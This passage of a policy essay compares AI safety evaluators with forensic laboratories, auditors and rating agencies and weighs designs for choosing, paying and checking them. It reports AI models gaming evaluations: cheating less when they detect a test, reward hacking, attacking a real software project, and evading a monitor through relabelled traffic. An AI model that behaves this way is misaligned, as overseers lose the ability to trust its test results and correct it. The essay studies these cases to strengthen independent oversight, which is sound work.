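Both fields also began using their methods before anyone had properly checked them. According to *How Trial Judges Should Think About Forensic Science Evidence*, the 2009 report found that "little rigorous systematic research" supported the basic premises of many forensic disciplines. In Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, José Orallo, a Cambridge researcher on machine learning evaluation, called the science of AI evaluation "non-existent". Orallo was responding to a dispute over tests of whether models secretly pursue their own goals, and blamed researchers who ignore lessons from the past.

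Experts can trust a weak method for years if they never find out when it was wrong. *Up to the Courts* quotes a forensic witness who said his error rate was zero because every case in which he testified had ended in a conviction. A developer would make a similar mistake if it took the absence of a known disaster as proof that its safety tests work.

Rare failures are especially hard to rule out by testing. The arithmetic used for Houston's blind tests implies that showing a failure happens less than once in a million conversations would take about three million tests with no failures. An evaluator might run that many short automated questions, but could hardly run that many tasks that each take an AI agent hours.

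*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) addresses the same difficulty for tests in which evaluators act as attackers. It concludes that below a certain failure rate, no benchmark of feasible size can certify a model as safe, so other kinds of evidence are needed. It also says that dismissing safety benchmarks as worthless is an overcorrection. It recommends reporting every result with the claim that result can support. American crime laboratories needed similar advice in 2009, when most of their reports omitted the uncertainty in their results.

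AI evaluators may find it harder to catch up than forensic scientists have. A study of fingerprint examiners stays useful for years because fingerprints don't change. But the leading AI developers release a new model about every two months, according to a count that Kalkar and colleagues cite, and a test that worked on one model may miss a fault in the next.

The comparison also holds for the culture that examiners share with their clients, but AI evaluators may share tools with the company as well as friends and ideas. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) points out that professional codes treat independence as a yes-or-no question about people and money. An evaluator who meets that standard may still use an AI auditor built on the same model as the system being examined, or run the auditor on the client's computers.

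Similar models tend to fail together and to prefer their own outputs, so a panel of AI judges can have far fewer independent opinions than members. METR's assessment of Anthropic raises a mild form of this concern because METR used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly for data analysis. Nothing suggests that this distorted the findings, but a conflict-of-interest form limited to jobs and shares would not cover the tokens. *Who Audits Whom* argues for grading independence instead of declaring it.

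### The client wants a different answer

Since developers usually want a clean result where the police want a match, a lenient AI evaluator will tend to make errors of impunity.

Forensic reformers have paid less attention to that kind of mistake. *The Neglected Error* (2024) criticizes both the 2009 report and a 2016 report by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology for concentrating on false matches. A table in the 2016 report, for instance, gives only the false positives from the studies it covers. Both reports also accept weaker evidence for ruling a suspect out than for declaring a match. The 2009 committee thought it reasonable to assume that bite marks could sometimes reliably exclude someone, despite the method's weaknesses.

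That leniency is easier to defend in a criminal court, because criminal law treats convicting an innocent person as worse than freeing a guilty one. In AI evaluation, the same leniency would let evaluators call a model safe on weaker evidence than they would need to call it dangerous. When the possible harm is severe, they should probably require stronger evidence to call a model safe than to call it dangerous, and forensic science offers little help in working out how to do that.

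Inconclusive results also have different effects in the two fields. An inconclusive firearms report leaves a prosecutor without a match, while an inconclusive AI evaluation usually leaves the developer free to release its model, unless release requires a clear pass. Kalkar and colleagues want "insufficient evidence" to be a separate formal result, so that a company can't obtain a pass by withholding information.

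### The client is the one under test

The police send a laboratory evidence about somebody else, whereas a developer that commissions an evaluation submits its own product. The police can use an unwelcome finding, because when the evidence excludes a suspect, detectives know to look for another one. A developer can also use one, by fixing the fault, but it has to pay for the repair and accept the delay and bad publicity.

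Some AI evaluations fit the forensic pattern better. When the US government institute reported on DeepSeek, it was evaluating someone else's product, and the report suited the institute's parent department. That put the institute in a position much closer to a police laboratory's. A hospital that hires an evaluator before buying a chatbot is also having another company's product examined, but it mostly wants to know the truth.

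### Nobody has the defendant's role

A defendant has a lawyer, a strong reason to find mistakes, and the right to question the analyst in front of a jury. The people a dangerous AI model might harm usually don't know they are at risk, and they have no right to see the evaluator's evidence.

*Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software* describes a framework in which the defence chooses the inputs that matter most to its case, such as people from a particular demographic group, and the measure of performance, such as how often the software wrongly includes a defendant in a forensic sample. In an AI evaluation, the evaluator and the developer settle these questions between them, and no opponent can insist on a harder test.

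Courts often fall well short of this ideal, since many defendants have no forensic expert of their own. A released AI model is also easier to recheck than a DNA sample, which a laboratory can use up. Anyone with an account can question the model repeatedly, including journalists, academics and the developer's rivals. But this checking starts only after release, and it ends when the developer withdraws the model.

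### The developer owns what the evaluator needs

Adan and colleagues examined 12 African projects that evaluated AI between 2022 and 2025. They asked who designed each evaluation and who controlled the computing power, data, funding and model access behind it. Evaluators who controlled only the design never achieved more than partial independence. A laboratory in Nairobi or London can write an excellent test but can't run it without access to the model.

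The police also control much of what a crime laboratory sees, but a court can order them to hand over evidence in a particular case. AI evaluators mostly depend on agreements with developers for access. The embedded pilots that OpenAI announced in November are voluntary, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, judged that they fell short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised. One pilot lasts six weeks, on terms the evaluator negotiated with OpenAI, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. This difference should narrow in 2028, when Illinois gives auditors a legal right to the material they need.

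Control over information is also in tension with one of the best forensic remedies, telling the examiner less. Forensic scientists disagree about this remedy. In 2022, 16 of them from six countries published the Sydney Declaration, in which they complained that forensic scientists had become technicians who test items cut off from their context. They wanted scientists back at the crime scene, forming hypotheses and directing the collection of evidence, as Undark's *When does context become bias?* (2025) recounts.

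AI evaluators have a strong argument for being given more context. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model could not have caught the behaviour behind the attack on Hugging Face, because it arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on how the company monitors its models, which nobody can discover by questioning the model. The argument is sound, although Apollo wants to become an embedded evaluator itself. An evaluator has to know how the company trains and uses a model to decide what to test, but not which result would keep the launch on schedule, so some of the forensic remedy could still apply.

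### Models that suspect a test

An AI model may behave differently because it is being tested, which a forensic sample cannot do. Houston's staff disguise blind tests so that the examiner won't recognize them, whereas AI evaluators have to worry that the model will detect the test.

Models have become better at recognizing when they are being evaluated. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that the UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, and found that it correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. But it disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Evaluators who rely on a model to say that it recognizes a test will therefore miss most cases.

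Anthropic has since used tools that read a model's internal activity as well as its words. An investigator reviews each transcript with these tools, and an AI judge scores how far awareness of a test affected what the model did. The scores linked that awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. However, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, an objection cheema (2026) raises in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Readers can't correct the test results for the effect without knowing its direction and size.

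A small experiment with another Anthropic model suggests the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a "honeypot", a task designed to tempt a model to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts. When peralice added a line at the start saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring "agent behaviour", the rate fell to 7%. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1, with rates of 57% and 53%.

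On a wider set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and the older Opus 5.5 about 30%. But Fable 5.2 did cheat on an ordinary programming task with an exploitable scoring system. In peralice's view, the two models probably lie and exploit weak scoring about equally often, and Fable 5.2 is mainly better at recognizing honeypots. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. If it is right, a customer who chose a model by its honeypot score could be badly misled about its honesty.

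Models can behave worse in tests than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in real use, on long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six made the right decision less often in the tests than in comparable real situations. The gap was largest for the models that most often voiced a wrong guess about what the test was measuring.

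Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Telling them only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Stating the correct purpose or a false one moved the results substantially, in opposite directions. This fits peralice's result better than it first appears to, because peralice's added line also hinted at the purpose. A model's belief about what the evaluator wants may matter more than whether it suspects a test.

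The UK institute faced a harder version of the problem after Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during one of its tests. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the episode in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

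Good behaviour is harder to interpret. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), newer Claude models behaved better in the institute's replays, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the cause was improved training or awareness of the test.

Making evaluators independent doesn't stop a model from recognizing a test. The model reacts to clues in the test itself, such as an invented company or a suspiciously convenient password, and those clues are the same whoever pays the evaluator. The UK institute takes no fees from developers, and Opus 4.6 still recognized its tests.

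An outsider may even do worse than the developer, because the developer has records of real use. Hsu and Arnesen could measure the gap between tests and real use because they work at OpenAI. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes monitoring models during training and inside the company, and simulating their deployment. Outsiders can't do most of that without the company's cooperation, which is one reason Apollo gives for wanting deeper access. An independent evaluator with that access could be more willing than the developer to measure and publish the effect that cheema found missing.

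The closest precedent for a language model that recognizes tests is Volkswagen, which programmed diesel cars to detect an official emissions test and pollute less during it. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but a language model can learn to recognize tests without anyone intending it.

### Is auditing or credit rating a closer precedent?

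Others in the field usually draw their precedent from finance. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* calls financial auditing "perhaps the closest analogy". Before the American securities laws of 1933 and 1934, companies made claims about their own financial health, much as AI developers now make claims about safety. Fathom adds that every assurance profession took decades to develop, usually in response to crises.

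Auditing is a better comparison than forensic science for the AI evaluator's commercial position. The client is the party being examined, usually pays, and wants a clean report that investors and other outsiders will rely on. Auditors have also had to deal with clients who buy other services from them, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars American auditors from selling certain services to companies they audit. Kalkar and colleagues would similarly bar IVOs from selling advice or repairs to the developers they evaluate.

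Credit rating is a better guide than auditing to what happens when clients can shop around for an evaluator. The agencies that rated securities before the 2008 crisis were officially recognized, but they still gave top grades to securities backed by risky mortgages. A rating is also a forecast, as many AI safety findings are, whereas an audit mostly concerns what has already happened.

This history counts against relying on licences alone. Under Gillian Hadfield's proposal for "regulatory markets", governments would license private regulators, and AI developers would have to pay those regulators to oversee them. Dean Ball favours a related scheme and compares it to bank supervision. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* criticizes such plans, mainly because they would let developers hire their own regulators.

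How closely an evaluator resembles an auditor depends on its task. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes assessments that check a developer's own work from those that apply different methods to the same safety claims. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are of the first kind and closely resemble audits. When the UK institute attacks a model's safeguards, its work is more like a laboratory's because it produces the finding itself.

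Even the audit-like work has no equivalent of the settled accounting rules that financial auditors rely on. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which takes auditing as its model, calls for AI auditors to define their own measures and criteria instead of just validating those a company has selected. Crash testing is easier because its procedures are settled. Euro NCAP has published standardized safety ratings for new cars since 1997, and manufacturers take part voluntarily, according to *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem*. Engineers broadly agree on what happens in a crash, whereas an AI evaluator often has to work out first what the test should be.

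| | Crime laboratory | Financial auditor | Credit rating agency | AI evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it examines | Evidence about a suspect | The client's accounts | The client's securities | Usually the developer's model or safety practices |
| What the client usually hopes for | A match | A clean opinion | A high grade | A finding that the model is safe |
| Who can formally challenge a finding | The defendant, at trial | Regulators, and investors who sue | Regulators, and investors who sue | In most cases, nobody |
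| How mistakes come to light | DNA tests, rival experts, blind tests | Investigations, bankruptcies | Defaults | Incidents and later tests |

Forensic science is a better guide than auditing to the problem of honest experts with poor methods. The FBI's hair examiners apparently believed what they told juries, and stricter rules about fees would not have corrected them. Evidence of unconscious bias is not unique to crime laboratories, since auditing researchers have studied it too, and Kalkar and colleagues cite some of their work. Blind tests are more distinctive because the testers know the right answer. Houston's quality staff know how much alcohol was in the blood they bought, whereas a regulator reviewing an audit gives a second opinion on accounts whose true state may still be uncertain.

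Only the forensic record shows what happened when governments moved examiners out of the control of the people who used their findings, as Massachusetts, Houston and Washington, D.C. did. Auditors and rating agencies already belonged to separate firms when their major scandals occurred, so we can learn a good deal from their history about fees and competition but nothing about the effect of separation.

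## How could AI evaluators be chosen, paid and checked?

No current law stops an AI developer from picking its own evaluator, but some proposals would. The main designs differ in who chooses and pays the evaluator and who would notice if it did a bad job.

| Design | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Who checks the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed verifier | Developer, from a licensed list | Developer | Licensing agency |
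| Pooled fund | Fund's administrator | Developers, through a compulsory fee | Separate oversight body |
| Compulsory insurance | Insurer | Developer, through premiums | Insurer, which pays for missed dangers |
| Government evaluator | Government | Taxpayers, or developers through fees | Legislators and government auditors |
| Graded audits | Undecided, though standard terms would limit shopping around | Undecided | An "auditor of auditors" |

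### What an honest report can cost

An evaluator that depends on repeat business can lose money by reporting bad news. Take some invented figures. A developer's future work is worth $5 million to an evaluator, which has a 90% chance of keeping that work after a favourable finding and a 50% chance after an adverse one. The expected cost of candour is the difference:

(0.90 × $5 million) − (0.50 × $5 million) = $2 million

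Many evaluators would accept that loss and report the truth. But they would then have less money for staff than their lenient rivals, who could gradually win more of the market even if nobody lied.

If somebody else assigns the work at random, the evaluator's findings no longer affect its chance of getting the next job, and this cost falls to zero. The evaluator may still fear losing access to the developer's models. Suppose, again with invented figures, that its other research needs this access and is worth $3 million, and that criticism raises the chance of losing access from 5% to 25%. Candour then still has an expected cost of $600,000. METR takes no fees from developers, so the risk that matters for METR is losing access, and changing who pays would not remove it.

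### Licensed verifiers

In the design closest to current law, the government licenses verifiers and the developer hires one. LawAI opposes this design but fairly summarizes its supporters' argument that legislators and agencies understand frontier AI less well than the companies building it, and that rules written in advance can't keep up. Private verifiers, supporters argue, are closer to the technology, and competition gives them a reason to improve their methods. A member of Fathom, which promotes the design, describes it in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* as a "crash test of the products themselves" rather than a check on whether a company kept its word.

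The main weakness is that competing firms try to please their customers, and here the customer wants a favorable report. Anthropic, which is paying Accenture to evaluate it, has more or less conceded this. When it announced the deal, it said that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, 2026). According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. That could pay for a lot of good work, but it also gives Accenture more to lose if Anthropic stops hiring it.

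The threat of losing a licence could offset the temptation to hide findings. In the invented example, hiding an adverse finding saves the evaluator $2 million. If losing its licence would cost it $20 million, the agency must catch more than one hidden finding in ten for the threat to work. An agency that mostly reads paperwork is unlikely to catch that many.

### A pooled fund

A pooled fund keeps an evaluator's findings from affecting whether it gets its next contract. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a voluntary fund to which each leading company would contribute about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund and choose, pay and rotate the evaluators, who could report interference through a protected channel.

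A company that disliked the results could stop contributing to a voluntary fund. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions about users' posts, has a version of this problem. Meta initially put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board, to last six years, but the board still relies on Meta to top it up. Kalkar and colleagues cite this example and want the law to make contributions compulsory. Their scheme would work roughly as follows:

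1. Developers pay a fee in advance, on a sliding scale that reflects how much evaluation their systems need. A publicly accountable body approves the fees and the fund's budget.
2. Evaluators bid for a job by submitting a plan. It states the question, the version of the system, the methods and the evidence they will need.
3. A committee whose members serve fixed terms rejects plans that are technically weak or insecure, and only then compares prices. If several evaluators qualify, the committee rotates the work or holds a competition.
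4. The developer may object to an evaluator by documenting a conflict of interest or a lack of expertise, but may not choose the replacement.
5. The fund pays the evaluator for completing agreed stages of the work, whatever the result. The fund's administrator doesn't need to see the findings, and Kalkar and colleagues think that seeing them could threaten its impartiality.

The fund would also set money aside for retests, incidents, new methods, new evaluators and public reporting. Since 1992, American drug companies have paid similar fees to help fund the government's review of their products.

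Unlike the Gujarat trial, which assigned auditors at random, this scheme would let an evaluator's past performance affect its chances of getting work. But an oversight body would judge that performance, and the developer's satisfaction would not count.

The main weakness is the power it gives the committee. If its members share the developers' view of which risks matter, or a government fills it with allies, evaluators who disagree may have nowhere else to find work. The fund would also be the dominant buyer, like the police in England and Wales, and could drive prices down until good evaluators left. Comparing prices only among adequate bids would help, but the fund would still need enough money to pay the winners. Rotating evaluators would achieve little where only two organizations can do a specialized job. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that many of the institutions they rely on do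 not exist yet.

### Compulsory insurance

LawAI would instead make developers buy liability insurance. An insurer that underestimated a danger would have to pay the resulting claims, so it would have a financial reason to look for faults. If it found any, it could charge more, demand changes or refuse cover.

The best argument for insurance is in an article from the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), which compares a homeowner with the insurer of a whole neighbourhood. Making one house fire-resistant also protects the houses next door. The owner has little reason to pay for that extra protection, but the neighbourhood's insurer gains from it. Similarly, an insurer that covered several AI developers would gain from safety research that no single developer wants to fund because its rivals would benefit too.

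Insurance can also make companies careless, because the insurer pays for the damage. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, examines when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect. Insurers in some industries have enforced safety codes and paid for research, but in others they have charged too little to win customers, or encouraged customers to hide information.

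Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, concludes that a broad requirement to buy ordinary insurance would do little good. Trout recommends compulsory cover for catastrophic risks only, from a single specialized insurer, ideally a mutual, which is owned by its policyholders. The law would also bar "pure captives", insurers owned by the one company they cover. Developers could not switch to a more lenient insurer, and each would have a reason to watch the others, since all would share the cost of a disaster. But the companies that owned a mutual would also be the ones it examined, and they would share an interest in low premiums and little publicity.

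The limit on what a policy pays strongly affects whether an insurer has reason to speak up about a fault. Suppose the evaluator with $2 million to lose is an insurer in a competitive market, and it has found a fault with a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of damage (these figures are also invented). If the insurer would have to pay the full amount, ignoring the fault costs it an expected $10 million, so it should speak up. If the policy pays at most $100 million, ignoring the fault costs it an expected $1 million, which is less than keeping the customer is worth.

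Many insurers do not want to cover AI. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked government for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. The main obstacle, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, is that insurers can't see which models their customers run or whether the promised safeguards exist. Insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify customers' precautions. AI insurers would therefore need evaluators too. Insurers would hire these evaluators themselves and would have little reason to publish what they find.

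### A government evaluator

A government evaluator doesn't have to win customers, and a legislature can give it powers that no private firm has. Fathom supports private verifiers, but its *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance* concedes that only government can set minimum requirements that apply to everyone. If an agency could demand access and block a release, a developer could not punish it by withdrawing a model, so both costs in the invented example would largely disappear. The British and American institutes lack those powers, and developers can still turn them away.

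An agency can approve a product without testing it. Drug companies run their own clinical trials, and the Food and Drug Administration reviews the results. An AI agency that worked this way would still have to trust tests that the developer designed and ran.

The main weakness of a government evaluator is the government's own stake in AI's success. Such an evaluator may also struggle to hire. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that even the body that licenses evaluators might do better outside government, where it could avoid political shifts, funding restrictions and salary caps. Salary caps would be a bigger problem for a government evaluator that had to compete with Anthropic and OpenAI for researchers.

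### Graded audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* is mainly about what an audit should examine and how far readers can rely on it. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, used to run OpenAI's policy research and now heads AVERI, which launched in January 2026, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

The proposal has four levels of assurance. Level 1 matches the best current practice, in which auditors still take much of what the company tells them on trust. At level 2, the near-term goal for the most advanced developers, auditors see more private information and examine the company as a whole. At level 4, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at level 3 or 4. In every audit, the auditors would also state the assumptions behind their conclusions, and the conclusions would lapse when those assumptions stopped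 being true.

The best argument for this design is that it shows readers how much they can rely on a clean report. It would also prevent some narrow audits that miss the main risk. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* cites a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. An audit's breadth also depends on who chooses its questions. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to confirm or refute the developer's safety claims. That produces clear answers, but a developer could leave out the claim it is least able to defend. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes letting auditors define their own measures.

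Its main weakness is that it doesn't specify a funding model, though it calls for urgent work on alternatives to having the audited company pay. It could therefore be combined with a pooled fund or insurance. It also proposes standard terms and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, and a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Such a body could catch the hidden findings that a licensing agency might miss.

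### Checking the evaluator's work

Evaluators need to be tested, whoever pays them. A testing body could adapt Houston's blind tests by planting flaws for evaluators to find. It might give an evaluator a model trained to cheat in certain situations, a log containing a false figure, or a copy of a monitoring system with part of it switched off. It should also include some systems without flaws, to catch evaluators who raise false alarms.

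A model with a known flaw can be a hard test for evaluators. Anthropic's automated checks failed to detect severe misalignment in Hacker-Opus, a model that seeks high scores by illegitimate means. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model nevertheless had a strong tendency to join in a simulated version of the attack on Hugging Face. Human evaluators might do better, and testing them on a model with a planted flaw would show whether they do.

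Such tests would be few, because a thorough evaluation takes weeks. By the arithmetic used for Houston's results, an evaluator that found all 20 planted flaws could still be missing up to about 14% of similar ones. The developer would probably have to help prepare the test, and could then warn an evaluator it liked. Blind tests would also be harder to run on embedded evaluators, who might see from the training records that a flaw was being planted.

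A second evaluator should also have the right to retest, so the developer would have to keep the exact version of the model that was tested, with its settings, tools and logs. A model can give different answers to the same question, so the second evaluator must repeat the test enough times to tell whether its results differ from the first evaluator's by more than chance. Under Kalkar and colleagues' scheme, the fund would pay a separate panel for retests, and neither the companies nor the first evaluator could veto them. After a repair, the first evaluator would check that it worked and had not caused a new fault.

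Evaluators should also finalize their findings before the developer comments on them. This is like requiring a fingerprint examiner to record the features of a crime-scene print before seeing the suspect's. Kalkar and colleagues propose that evaluators file their plan before testing, explain any changes, and report unplanned tests separately. The developer would respond to the final findings, and unresolved disputes would stay on the record.

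*Frontier AI Auditing* and Charnock and colleagues would give the company a chance to correct factual errors before publication. This is sensible because an outsider can misread a log, but the company can also use it to argue for softer wording. Keeping the versions from before and after the company's corrections solves most of the problem. When METR updated its review of Anthropic's February risk report, it published the original and the update, with an appendix listing the differences.

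Evaluators will make mistakes, and the public should be able to see them. Kalkar and colleagues want an oversight body to re-examine a random sample of evaluations, as well as those that have high stakes or draw credible complaints. An evaluator whose conclusions lacked support would have to redo the work at its own expense. But the public might not learn which evaluator had failed, because the scheme would release performance trends only anonymously. Houston's laboratory, by contrast, publishes its errors under its own name. Publishing AI evaluators' errors by name would help insurers and deployers compare them. The record should state who found each error, because a bare count would penalize the evaluators that check their own work most carefully.

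A duty to disclose unfavourable results should also cover how the evaluators were chosen and paid. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025 on how fully they explained this. The average was 0.15 out of 2. Seventeen reports scored zero, including all seven by outside evaluators, among them METR and the UK institute. These scores measure disclosure, so they don't show that anyone paid for a favourable result. METR has since disclosed much more.

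The duty should also begin before testing, because otherwise a developer could drop an evaluation that was going badly. Charnock and colleagues discuss an "exit clause" that would let a developer block publication as long as the public learned the purpose and dates of the work. They recommend guarantees against blocking, but disclosing the dates is a useful minimum. If a register listed each evaluation at the start, anyone could see which reports never appeared.

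### Should evaluators work inside the company?

Embedded evaluators can find faults that outsiders would probably miss. In a March 2026 pilot, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors its internal AI agents. The monitor checked only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and changing one setting relabelled the traffic so that the monitor ignored it. METR called this "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems. METR also found that the monitor missed calls to subagents, the helpers that an agent starts, and Anthropic fixed that fault within a day.

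Working on site can also be more secure, because the developer doesn't have to send access keys over the internet and can require evaluators to use the developer's computers. It makes follow-up questions easier too. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI, they planned to spend two days there but spent six, because OpenAI agreed to extra visits.

But working inside a company doesn't guarantee evaluators access. At OpenAI, the investigators could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that often made mistakes. Apollo Research warns that embedding evaluators may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if companies give their findings little weight.

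The argument for distance is that people who share an office form personal ties. Gyges points out that an accountant who has lived with or dated someone who works for a client would generally have a conflict of interest.

American nuclear regulators accept this risk and station at least two resident inspectors at every plant. But the inspectors work for a government agency, and the plant can't end the arrangement. Charnock et al. suggest rotating embedded evaluators, or having colleagues who have never worked at the company review their findings. Review seems better where evaluators are scarce, because the people who understand the company can stay. Using several evaluators also helps, since one team's friendships then matter less. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November, according to Mowshowitz.

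On balance, embedding evaluators in a company is worth the risk for questions about how the company trains, monitors and uses its models. It adds much less for questions about how a finished model responds to users, which outsiders can test remotely. If some evaluators stay outside, they will also have no colleagues at the company to offend, and a testing body can more easily test them blind.

### Delay and lost expertise

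All these safeguards take time. METR's pilot at Anthropic in March took three weeks, but its later assessment of how fast the company was improving its models took eleven, longer than the roughly two months between model releases at leading developers. Embedded evaluators can avoid some of the delay by testing versions of a model while training continues. But vetting them, setting up their equipment and answering their questions takes engineers and security staff away from other work. Evaluation organizations may also have to take people off their tests of models awaiting release.

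Charnock and colleagues note that a company that invites evaluators in also takes on legal and reputational risks that a more secretive rival avoids. That is an argument for requiring every leading developer to accept evaluators, rather than leaving embedding voluntary.

Rules on evaluators' ties to AI companies could keep some of the best people out of the field. Certain senior American bank examiners must wait a year before taking a paid job at a bank they supervised. The same rule for AI evaluators would reduce the temptation to please a future employer, but it might also discourage researchers from becoming evaluators, especially if an AI company pays much more. Charnock and colleagues think excluding everyone with past ties to a developer would be impractical and undesirable, and prefer disclosing and managing conflicts. One way would be to let a former employee explain the company's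 systems to the other evaluators but take no part in judging their old team's work.
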